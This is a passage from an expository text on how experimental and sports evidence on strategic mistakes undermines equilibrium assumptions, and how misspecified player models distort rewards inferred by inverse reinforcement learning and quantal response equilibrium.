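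McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that a small number of altruists could explain why players passed, because a selfish player who thinks the opponent might be generous benefits from imitating generosity for a while. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) removed the reason for generosity by keeping the total constant, starting with two equal pots, and making the division less equal with each pass. Engineering & Science reports that more than half of the games still went past the first move, although they ended soon afterwards. The researchers then turned to a model in which people make mistakes and expect others to make them.

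### Mistakes that cost little

A player in a Nash equilibrium never chooses an inferior action, however small the loss. Real players are more likely to choose one when the loss is small. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a series of games once each. In each game, behaviour matched the equilibrium in one version but departed far from it when the payoffs were changed.

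In one of these games, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty to the one who claimed less. Each player wants to claim one cent less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180. With a penalty of 180, about 80% of players did claim the minimum, but with a penalty of 5, about 80% claimed the maximum. Against an opponent who claims 180, a player who claims 300 instead of 180 loses only 5 cents under the small penalty but 180 under the large one, so the error is more common when the penalty is small.

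Twenty-five pairs of players also played matching pennies. The row player got 80 cents if the choices matched (up and left, or down and right) and 40 if they didn't, and the column player got the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff for up and left.

| Row player's payoff for up-left | Up, in equilibrium | Up, observed | Left, in equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
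| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

As in the earlier two-by-two game, the row player's equilibrium mixture doesn't depend on the row player's own payoffs. But the row players in the experiment favored the action with the large prize and avoided the one with the small prize. The column players anticipated this and moved most of the way to their own equilibrium frequencies.

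### Mixing in exact proportions

Goeree and Holt's subjects had no chance to learn, but the students in Selten and Chmura's experiments had many. Each of the 864 students played a single two-by-two game for 200 rounds, against opponents drawn at random from a group of four, and saw the opponent's choice and payoff after every round. In Game 1, whose payoffs appeared earlier, column players would go left 91% of the time in equilibrium, but they did so 69% of the time. Row players would go up 9% of the time in equilibrium, and they did so 8% of the time. Departures were smaller in games whose equilibrium was close to an even mixture. In Game 6, the equilibrium frequencies were 45% for up and 64% for left, and the observed frequencies were 45% and 60%.

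In Game 1, the row players' mistakes cost more than the column players' did, even though the row players look almost perfect and the column players look careless. Column players went left 69% of the time, so a row player earned an average of 6.9 points by going up and 9.3 by going down, a loss of about 2.4 points for each choice of up. Row players went up 8% of the time, so a column player gained an average of only 0.13 points by going left instead of right. Even after so much practice, players still missed the equilibrium where missing it cost them almost nothing. Going right nearly a third of the time cost the average column player about 8 points over all 200 rounds, or 13 euro cents, when subjects took home about 24 euros.

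Game 7 has the same equilibrium as Game 1. Selten and Chmura built it by adding a constant to the row player's payoffs whenever the column player goes right, and to the column player's whenever the row player goes up. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so it shouldn't influence their choices. Yet the column players went left only 56% of the time, and the row players went up 14% of the time. One possible reason is that players can gain by cooperating in Game 7. In a pilot experiment with a similar game, subjects often reported trying to cooperate.

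Selten and Chmura compared five models and ranked Nash equilibrium last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found errors in the calculations. After they corrected the errors, Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, and the other four models fitted about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied that quantal response equilibrium still does less well than two models in which players respond to small samples of past play.

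### Caring about more than money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982, and many have followed. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time.

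These rejections reflect what responders value and shouldn't be counted as errors. The responder moves last, faces no uncertainty and has only two options, so the choice doesn't depend on beliefs or depth of reasoning. Someone who turns down $2 would rather have nothing than accept an insulting division, and that preference is part of their reward. The proposer can also make a high offer without being generous. If responders always accept $4 but accept $1 only half the time, offering $4 leaves the proposer with $6, while offering $1 leaves an average of $4.50. Both players may be in equilibrium in a game whose payoffs include fairness. The observer was wrong about what the payoffs include.

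Some departures from selfish play reflect real preferences, which an observer would miss by treating every departure as a mistake. Others are mistakes, and an observer who took them for preferences would wrongly conclude, for example, that people like guessing 33. Games with a constant total, such as the race to 100, help to distinguish mistakes from preferences because no move can help both players at once.

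### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A theorem supports Kuleshov and Schrijvers's worry that equilibrium may describe people poorly because it is hard to compute. In 2005 and 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng then proved it for games with only two players. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. Solving one is like looking for the end of a path in a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or join. The searcher starts where one path begins, so that path must end somewhere, but the network may have more points than anyone could visit, and from each point the searcher can see only the next. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to this class, and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Computer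 scientists generally expect that no such method exists.

If people reliably reached an equilibrium in every large game, and a computer could simulate them efficiently, the simulation would be a fast method of this kind. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that any natural process of learning or reasoning finds equilibria in all games. But it applies to the worst cases, so a particular large game may be easy to solve. Two-player games with a constant total payoff are easy at any size because linear programming solves them. Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute, so the theorem counts less against estimators that assume only that people play a correlated equilibrium.

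Computational difficulty doesn't explain the experiments above either. The equilibrium of the guessing contest can be derived in two sentences, and that of a two-by-two game in a line of algebra. People missed these equilibria because they expected their opponents to depart from equilibrium, or because the mistakes reduced their payoffs only slightly.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

The best evidence for equilibrium comes from professional sport. A footballer taking a penalty must choose a side before knowing which way the goalkeeper will go. If both mix as equilibrium requires, kicks to the left and right score equally often, and earlier choices don't help predict later ones. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found both patterns in 1,417 penalties taken by professional players. He also examined 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually, each involved in at least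 30 kicks. He could reject equal scoring rates for only two of the kickers, when chance alone would produce about one rejection.

A test on one player with only thirty kicks will miss all but very large errors. If the player scores 80% of the time and kicks 15 times to each side, chance could easily produce a gap of 25 percentage points between the scoring rates on the two sides. Kickers also face different goalkeepers, and the best mixture may depend on the goalkeeper.

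Tennis avoids much of this problem, since the same two people face each other dozens of times in an afternoon. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches to test whether serves to the receiver's left and right won the point equally often, which depends on how well the receiver divides attention between the two sides. The test did not reject equality for men, although it decisively rejected equilibrium in a classic laboratory experiment with only 5,250 decisions. Women's play fit equilibrium less closely, but the mismatch came from matches with lower-ranked receivers. When the receiver ranked in the top half, the women's results were also consistent with equilibrium.

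The prediction that serves should be unpredictable was less accurate. Both men and women showed patterns in the direction of successive serves, with stronger patterns among women than men and among lower-ranked men than higher-ranked ones. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have a stronger incentive to play well because the serve matters more in men's tennis, where servers win 64% of points, than in women's, where they win 58%. A man therefore loses more than a woman does by serving predictably or guarding the wrong side.

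Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, find less support for equilibrium play. They add serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option, and let the chance of winning a point depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went. For most of the elite servers they studied, the three directions did not have equal chances of winning. They calculate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better. The scoring system magnifies small advantages, so raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game to 62%. Anderson and colleagues attribute the suboptimal choices mainly to servers' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, because the choices were close to optimal given those beliefs.

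The two tennis studies conflict less than they seem to, because a player might serve left too often at some scores and too seldom at others, and still win equally often on both sides over a match. The estimated gains also assume that the receiver keeps playing as before, and Anderson and colleagues say that a receiver would eventually adapt. Taking the two studies together, I think equilibrium describes professionals' average success well and their individual decisions less well. In other sports, Anderson and colleagues find strong support for equilibrium in penalty kicks, but strong evidence against it in play-calling on first downs in American football and in where baseball pitchers aim.

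### When practice leads to equilibrium

Laboratory groups can also get close to equilibrium with practice. In the guessing contests where the target was four-thirds of the average, the best choice soon became 100 and stayed there, and the share of players choosing it rose from 16% in the second round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. When the target was half or two-thirds of the average, the best choice kept falling as guesses fell, and groups took longer to converge. In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), Cox and James found that play in the centipede game also moves towards equilibrium when people play ten rounds against changing opponents.

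In the cases that favour equilibrium, players meet the same simple situation again and again, see what the opponent did, and learn the result at once. In sport the total payoff is constant, so fairness and cooperation don't affect play, and opponents soon exploit a predictable player. Selten and Chmura's students had the repetition and feedback, and half of their games had a constant total payoff. But they lacked serious stakes and years of experience, and they changed opponents every round, so nobody could learn and exploit a particular person's habits.

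This kind of skill may not transfer to new settings. Gauriot and colleagues report that one study found that professional footballers played equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but a second team failed to replicate this, and a reanalysis found the original data inconsistent with equilibrium. The chess players who could solve one version of the race to 100 also performed noticeably differently when the permitted numbers ran from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 9. A driver who has merged thousands of times may therefore know what to expect on the ramp they use every day but not in a city they are visiting.

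### Which models predict best

From 2010 onwards, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared player models by fitting each to some games and testing its predictions on others. They pooled data from many published experiments on initial play, meaning people's choices in games they haven't met before. *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents* (Chui, 2023) reviews the results. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly, and the best predictions came from quantal cognitive hierarchy models. In these models, players reason to different depths and respond to a mixture of players who reason less deeply. They are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one.

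These models need a description of level-0 players, who don't reason about the other players. Researchers usually assumed that level-0 players choose at random, but Wright and Leyton-Brown got better predictions by letting them follow simple rules that take account of the payoffs. The change matters because they estimate that a substantial share of people are at this level. Chui nevertheless regards equilibrium as a reasonable assumption for firms that interact repeatedly, or for people who play the same game many times. That view fits the evidence from sport better than it fits the behavior of Selten and Chmura's students.

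Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 one-shot, two-player games. A neural network trained on these data predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioural theories did. They then modified the network to make it interpretable and found that the quality of people's responses and the depth of their reasoning about others both varied with the game's complexity. A model that gives each person a fixed precision and a fixed depth of reasoning will therefore be wrong in some games even if it is right on average.

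## How a wrong player model becomes a wrong reward

An estimator that assumes equilibrium treats every action as a best response to what the other players actually do. If a player makes a mistake, the estimator can fit the action only by changing the payoffs, so it raises the payoff of the mistaken action or lowers that of the better one until the mistake looks like a best response. More data won't correct the payoffs if people keep making the same mistake, because the wrong payoffs will fit the new data too.

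### Three worked errors

In Game 1 of the experiments by Selten and Chmura, the row player gets 10 for up-left. The earlier formula, x = 9 + 10(1 − p)/p, recovers this payoff if the column players go left as often as equilibrium predicts. But the students playing column went left only 69% of the time, so the formula returns 13.5 instead of 10.

The extra 3.5 comes from the row players' mistakes. Against these column players, going up lowers a row player's average payoff by 2.4 points, but the row players still went up 8% of the time. The estimator assumes that players mix two actions only if both have the same average payoff, so it adds 2.4 points to the average payoff for going up. The up-left payoff counts in only 69% of rounds, so it has to rise by 2.4/0.69, or 3.5. If a different payoff is missing, the same 2.4 points produce a different error.

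| Row player's missing payoff | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Up-left | 10 | 13.5 |
| Up-right | 0 | 7.8 |
| Down-left | 9 | 5.5 |
| Down-right | 10 | 2.2 |

The row players' own choices would not have warned the observer, since they went up almost exactly as often as equilibrium predicts.

In a first-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium. Suppose they bid 70% of it instead. Their bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, and the inversion formula still doubles each bid. A bidder who values the object at 0.60 bids 0.42, so the observer infers a value of 0.84, which is 40% too high. A seller who applied equilibrium theory to these estimates would set the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, at 0.70 instead of the 0.50 that the theory gives for the true values. With a reserve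 of 0.70, neither bidder values the object enough to buy it in 49% of auctions, compared with 25% at 0.50.

The figure of 0.7 is invented, but people do tend to bid too much. *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions* (Grundl and Zhu, 2019) examines a 1989 experiment in which MBA students received random values between $0 and $30. With three bidders, 91% of bids were above the equilibrium prediction for people who care only about expected money, and with six bidders 74% were. Economists have proposed risk aversion, dislike of unknown odds and shallow reasoning as explanations, but haven't settled on one. Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know the bidders' true values, so overbidding is hard to detect. For instance, the bids in the example would fit equilibrium perfectly if values ran from 0 to 1.4.

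The inferred reward is stranger in the guessing contest. A player who guessed 33 because they expected the others to average 50 was trying to win. If we assume that the player's beliefs were correct, we have to infer that they knew a lower guess would do better but valued naming 33 more than the prize of 20 marks. Guesses fell from round to round, so this supposed preference for high numbers would have to fade within four rounds. An observer who noticed this could suspect that the players' beliefs had changed, rather than their preferences.

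### Any reward fits some kind of player

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate people's mistakes from their rewards, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of inferring both together. They define a planner as the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. A planner and a reward explain the person if together they produce exactly that behaviour.

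Every possible reward passes this test with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Take the through driver who yields to a ramp car that waits. Besides the true explanation, the observer can't rule out any of these:

- The driver wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The driver gets a reward for doing whatever they in fact do, and pursues it perfectly.
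- The driver hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.
- The driver wants the exact opposite of what they really want, and plans in a way that reverses the true planner.

Filming the driver in new situations would resolve some of the ambiguities described earlier, such as rewards that cancel over time, but it doesn't help here because each of these explanations can be adjusted to fit any new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the machine's shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

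Scientists often prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the person's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The habit explanation is just that description plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to the simplest possible. The explanation with the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs.

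These results assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence what people will pay. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem of the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

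The theorem is about a single decision-maker, but its proof applies equally to games, because a rule that ignores payoffs can generate the play of a whole group. The observer also has more to explain in a game, because each player's planner includes a way of forecasting the other players. Assuming equilibrium avoids the impossibility by fixing every planner in advance, but the assumed planners may be wrong.

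### Which errors an inference can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far real behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Their observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The model is robust to an error if every reward the observer could find this way is good enough. They consider two standards for this: the looser is that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

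They compare optimal choice with two models of imperfect choice. The noisy-choice model uses the same exponential rule, with precision λ, that Yu and colleagues use for their players, and applies it to the total reward expected from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. In the maximum-entropy model, a person trades off reward against randomness in their behaviour.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated when only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated when the whole ranking matters |
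|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and it can't recover the ranking even without errors |
| Noisy choice | Any, provided the best actions remain the most likely | A wrong precision |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

In Game 1, the row players chose down, the better action, 92% of the time. An observer who assumes optimal choice must conclude that the two actions are equally good, because the players chose both. An observer who allows for noise can infer that down is better, but needs the right precision to infer how much better.

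These theorems are also about single decision-makers. They carry over to methods that hold the rivals' strategies fixed and infer one player's rewards at a time, because the rivals are then part of that player's environment. Equilibrium applies the optimal-choice model to each player, so it tolerates no mistakes either. Skalse and Abate also find that none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition law. In a Markov game, the rivals' actions help determine the next state, so a player who forecasts those actions wrongly acts on a different transition law from the one the observer assumes.

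By these standards, a reward is either right or wrong. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how wrong a reward is, using a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition law can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

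Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91 for the motorway driver from earlier, whose real discount factor is 0.9. The observer can then add h(s) − 0.91 · h(s′) to the reward without changing the predicted behaviour. If h is 1,000 in the fast lane and 0 in the slow lane, the inferred reward is 91 instead of 1 for staying in the fast lane, and 999 instead of −1 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.91, staying is worth about 1,011 in total and leaving at most 1,006, so the driver stays, as in the film. But at the real discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth only 910 and leaving is worth 999. A machine that planned with the inferred reward and the correct discount factor would therefore take the driver out of the fast lane permanently.

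Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. For example, a driver who slightly prefers the fast lane behaves almost like one who slightly prefers the slow lane, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between rewards treats these preferences as opposites, however weak they are. A machine that put such a driver in the wrong lane would do little harm, so this result is less alarming than the one about discount factors.

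### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a negative result. They show that when actions vary continuously, for any recorded set of actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this person by adding a spike of extra probability around each recorded action, only for the true reward. The spikes are so narrow that they barely change the person's overall behaviour. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the person's bias has to match the observer's data exactly.

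They then give a condition that rules such cases out. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. If the logarithm of each action's probability is sufficiently curved as a function of the parameters, then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where c measures the curvature and D is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's. Halving D therefore halves the bound on the squared error. Roughly, the condition requires that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises doesn't become attractive again later. Even simple problems can break it. In a grid of nine squares, they describe a case in which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

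Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed player model affect the inferred reward, using simulated mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. These people often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers then inferred the pad's position from the program's play. The more closely the assumed player model matched the program, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

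Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and don't establish when the curvature condition holds. They also point out that two sets of parameters can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. These objections are sound, but much of the disagreement is about how many rewards the observer considers possible. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the pad, so the observer could never have inferred a reward of 999 for leaving the fast lane. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

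Game 1 with one missing payoff is a restricted problem of this kind. If the column players had gone left 90% of the time, close to the equilibrium frequency, the estimate for up-left would have been 10.1. The actual estimate of 13.5 is far off because the real players were far from equilibrium. In a game, one player's departure from equilibrium can also distort the estimate of another player's payoff. None of these single-agent results addresses that problem.

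### Weaker assumptions and known mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider inferring rewards hopeless, but they argue that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which behaviour alone can't supply. People must share such assumptions, since they judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. The need for some assumption doesn't justify assuming equilibrium, which experiments have repeatedly contradicted. Experimenters who set the payoffs can see how people turn payoffs into actions, and can use what they learn where payoffs are unknown. This also requires an assumption, that people make similar mistakes in both settings.

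Weaker assumptions can be enough for some purposes. Grundl and Zhu assume that nobody bids more than their value, and that nobody bids less than the bid that would maximize their expected profit against the actual bids. In the two-bidder example, a bid of 0.42 then implies a value between 0.42 and 0.84. The usual estimate becomes the upper limit, and the true value of 0.60 lies inside the range. This range is wide, but more competition narrows it. If six bidders' bids were evenly spread from zero, the upper limit would be only 20% above the bid. In the laboratory data, no bids broke the first assumption, but 28% of bids in six-bidder auctions broke the second. Grundl and Zhu report that their bounds on the distribution of values held anyway.

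An assumption weaker than equilibrium can still be wrong, or make little difference to the estimates. As Noti recounts, Nisan and Noti tested the assumption that players end up with little regret, meaning that no single action would have earned them much more in hindsight. Their estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods, but not significantly better. People's play also fitted the assumption only partly.

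Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that a person's irrational behaviour can reveal more about their reward than perfect play would, if the observer knows how the person is irrational. They simulated people who were short-sighted, optimistic, noisy or biased in other ways, and gave the observer the correct model of each. In small random decision problems, all but one type of bias they tested improved the inference at some strength.

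A simulated driving example shows how short-sighted planning can reveal a driver's reward. The observer had to work out which of four rewards a driver had, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching these drivers was about as informative as narrowing four possible rewards to two. Noise can help in a similar way, because a noisy optimizer picks the better option more often when the difference is large, while a perfect optimizer always picks it, however small the difference.

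The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as merely noisy, the inference was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour. In one maze, a short-sighted person went to a small nearby reward because they didn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The observer inferred that the two rewards were almost equally valuable. An observer that knew the type of bias often did better, even if it had the strength wrong. This result is more encouraging than the theorems of Skalse and Abate, but the observers had only a few dozen possible rewards to choose from. All the people were simulated, so the experiments don't show how an observer would identify a real person's bias.

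Chan and colleagues studied one person at a time, but mistakes can be informative in games too. In Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies games, for example, row players chose up far more often when up-left paid them more, although equilibrium predicts no change. An observer with a good model of such mistakes could estimate that payoff from the row players' choices, while an observer who assumes equilibrium has to infer it from the column players' choices alone.

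## Allowing for mistakes and for learning

In Game 1, row players lost an average of 2.4 points each time they went up, and an observer who assumes equilibrium can explain this only by changing a payoff. The alternative is to allow for mistakes in the model of the players. One approach assumes that people usually choose the better action, and that they make a mistake less often the more points it loses them. Another assumes only that, over many rounds, people learn to do about as well as they would have done by always playing their best single action.

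### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. In the most common version, logit QRE, player i chooses action a with probability

σᵢ(a) = exp(λ · uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ · uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)), summed over all of i's actions b,

where uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) is what action a earns on average against the others' actual behaviour and λ is the precision. With two actions, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals λ times the difference between their average payoffs. At λ = 1, a player picks an action that is better by 1 point 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 points 95% of the time. The adversarial method of Yu, Song and Ermon uses the same exponential rule, except that its players respond to the others' current actions and not to their average behaviour.

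Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that players make mistakes but have correct beliefs, so each player allows for the others' mistakes. In the Game 1 experiment, column players went left 69% of the time. Nash equilibrium predicts 91%, while QRE with λ = 1.05 predicts 64%. QRE comes much closer because column players had little to gain by going left. Row players went up 8% of the time, which is closer to the Nash prediction of 9% than to the QRE prediction of 4%.

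Correct beliefs are plausible after 200 rounds of feedback, but less so in a game that people play once. In Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies games, we can calculate the precision at which the formula fits each group's choices. When up-left paid the row player 320 cents, the precision was 28 per dollar for the row players and only 4.5 for the column players. When it paid 44 cents, the figures were 51 and 4. These estimates are rough because only 25 pairs played, but the column players look far more careless in both games. They also had the harder task, because their best action depended on whether the row players would chase the large prize or avoid the small one. An observer who assumes QRE has to attribute the column players' uncertainty about this to carelessness.

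### Recovering a payoff from noisy choices

Suppose again that the row player's payoff for up-left, x, is missing. Let p be the share of rounds in which the column player goes left and q the share in which the row player goes up. Under QRE,

ln(q/(1 − q)) = λ · [px − 9p − 10(1 − p)],

and solving for x gives

x = 9 + 10(1 − p)/p + ln(q/(1 − q)) / (λp).

The first two terms are the equilibrium estimate, and the last is a correction for mistakes. If row players seldom go up, q is below one half and the correction is negative, because up must be the worse action. Unlike under equilibrium, the row players' own choices now affect the estimate.

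Selten and Chmura report frequencies of p = 0.690 and q = 0.079 for Game 1. With these frequencies and λ = 1.05, the correction is −3.4, which lowers the estimate from 13.5 to 10.1. The true payoff is 10.

This success depends heavily on the choice of λ. Noti, who derives the formula, uses 1.05 because that value best fits the students' behaviour across all twelve games. Finding that value required knowing the payoffs. An observer who had to guess λ could get very different answers from the same data.

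| Assumed precision λ | Estimate of x |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 11.7 |
| 8.84 | 13.1 |
| Infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 13.5 |

Selten and Chmura originally published 8.84 as the best-fitting value, before Brunner and colleagues corrected their calculations. Anyone who relied on it would have gained almost nothing from allowing for mistakes.

A single λ may not suit both players either. In Game 1, the row players' choices fit a λ of about 1.0, but the column players' choices fit a λ of about 6. If the missing payoff is instead the column player's payoff for up-left, QRE with λ = 1.05 overestimates it by 8 points, while the equilibrium estimate is only 1.7 points too low. Row players went up in 8% of rounds, so a small error in the column player's average payoff becomes a large error in this one payoff.

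### Careful people and people who care

In the formula for x, the three known payoffs fix the scale. If the observer knows none of the payoffs, they can infer only the product of λ and the payoff differences from people's choices. As Selten and Chmura point out, multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying λ by that number. For example, a through driver who yields to a waiting car 12% of the time has log odds of 2 in favour of holding speed. This driver may prefer holding speed by 2 points with a λ of 1, or by 1 point with a λ of 2.

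Varying a price can separate how much people value an option from how carefully they choose. Suppose a driver takes a toll road 73% of the time when the toll is €2 and half the time when it is €3. The driver is indifferent at €3, so the time saved must be worth €3. Lowering the toll by €1 raises the log odds of taking the road by about 1, so λ, which measures how carefully the driver chooses, is about 1 per euro. This works only if the driver is equally careful at both tolls and a euro matters equally at both.

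Without such an anchor, comparisons between people are unreliable. If a second driver yields to waiting cars 27% of the time, that driver's log odds of holding speed are 1. The first driver may care twice as much about holding speed or may be more consistent. A machine that assumed the same λ for everyone and maximized the sum of their inferred rewards would give the most weight to the people who make the fewest mistakes.

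### What noise can explain

The exponential rule comes from a more general description of mistakes. Each player adds a random error, zero on average, to the payoff of every action, then picks the action with the highest total. Logit QRE follows if the errors are independent draws from one particular distribution. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that if the observer doesn't assume that distribution, QRE can fit any behaviour in any single game, provided every action has some chance of occurring. This remains true if the observer assumes that the errors are independent across actions, or that they have the same distribution for every action, as long as the observer doesn't assume both.

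Suppose action A is worth 1 point less than action B. A player overrates A by 1.5 points nine times in ten and underrates it by 13.5 points the tenth time. These errors average zero, yet the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. An observer who allows such errors can match any payoffs to any choice frequencies. Haile and colleagues conclude that data from one game would then contain no information about the payoffs. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward fits some kind of planner, but here the players still have correct beliefs and respond to payoffs.

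*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responded to an earlier version of this result by restricting how players can behave. It requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, probabilities to change smoothly with payoffs, an action to become more likely when its own average payoff rises, and better actions to be more likely than worse ones. The last condition is enough to set an upper limit on x in Game 1. Row players chose down more often than up, so down must earn more on average, and x must be below the equilibrium estimate of 13.5. To get a single number for x, the observer has to assume a specific relationship between payoffs and mistakes.

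Haile and colleagues suggest testing such assumptions by changing a game's payoffs. If the distribution of errors stays the same and only one action's average payoff rises, players must choose that action more often. The evidence they review on whether the distribution stays the same is mixed. One study explained behaviour in the traveler's dilemma under different penalties with a single distribution. Another formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and others found that the best-fitting precision changed with the size of the payoffs or with experience. An observer therefore can't safely assume that someone's λ measured in one game will apply in another.

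The inferred rewards also depend on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose a driver takes the motorway half the time and a back road half the time. If the observer lists the back road as two nearly identical routes, each gets a quarter of the trips, and logit QRE implies that each is worse than the motorway by 0.69/λ, even though the driver is indifferent between the motorway and the back road. This happens because logit QRE assumes that errors are independent across actions, but a driver who misjudges one of two nearly identical routes will probably misjudge the other as well.

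### When there is only one equilibrium

There can still be multiple equilibria when choices are noisy. With the merge payoffs from earlier and precision λ = 1, there are three quantal response equilibria. In one, the ramp driver goes 88% of the time and the through driver yields 99% of the time. In another, these figures are 1% and 12%, and in the third, 34% and 66%. When λ is below 0.5, each driver responds so weakly to the other that there is only one equilibrium. At λ = 0.4, for instance, the ramp driver goes 39% of the time and the through driver yields 61% of the time.

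Several conditions guarantee a single QRE. Selten and Chmura prove that there is only one in two-by-two games like theirs, where the only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing. Zero-sum games also have a single QRE at any finite precision. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for games with any number of players. It collects the costs that players impose on one another in a matrix C and requires that C plus its transpose have no negative eigenvalues. Each player's block of costs that depend on that player's own strategy must also be symmetric. An ordinary two-player game has no such blocks, so it meets the condition only if the interaction is zero-sum. The merge does not meet it, because both drivers want to avoid a crash.

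The formula for x takes the opponents' frequencies from the data, so it works even when a game has several equilibria, provided all the data come from one of them. Several equilibria can still cause problems for an observer who solves the game for each guess at the payoffs, and for one who wants to predict behaviour under new rules. Yu, Salfity and colleagues address the second case by designing tolls and subsidies meant to make safe driving the only equilibrium.

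### Inference in zero-sum games

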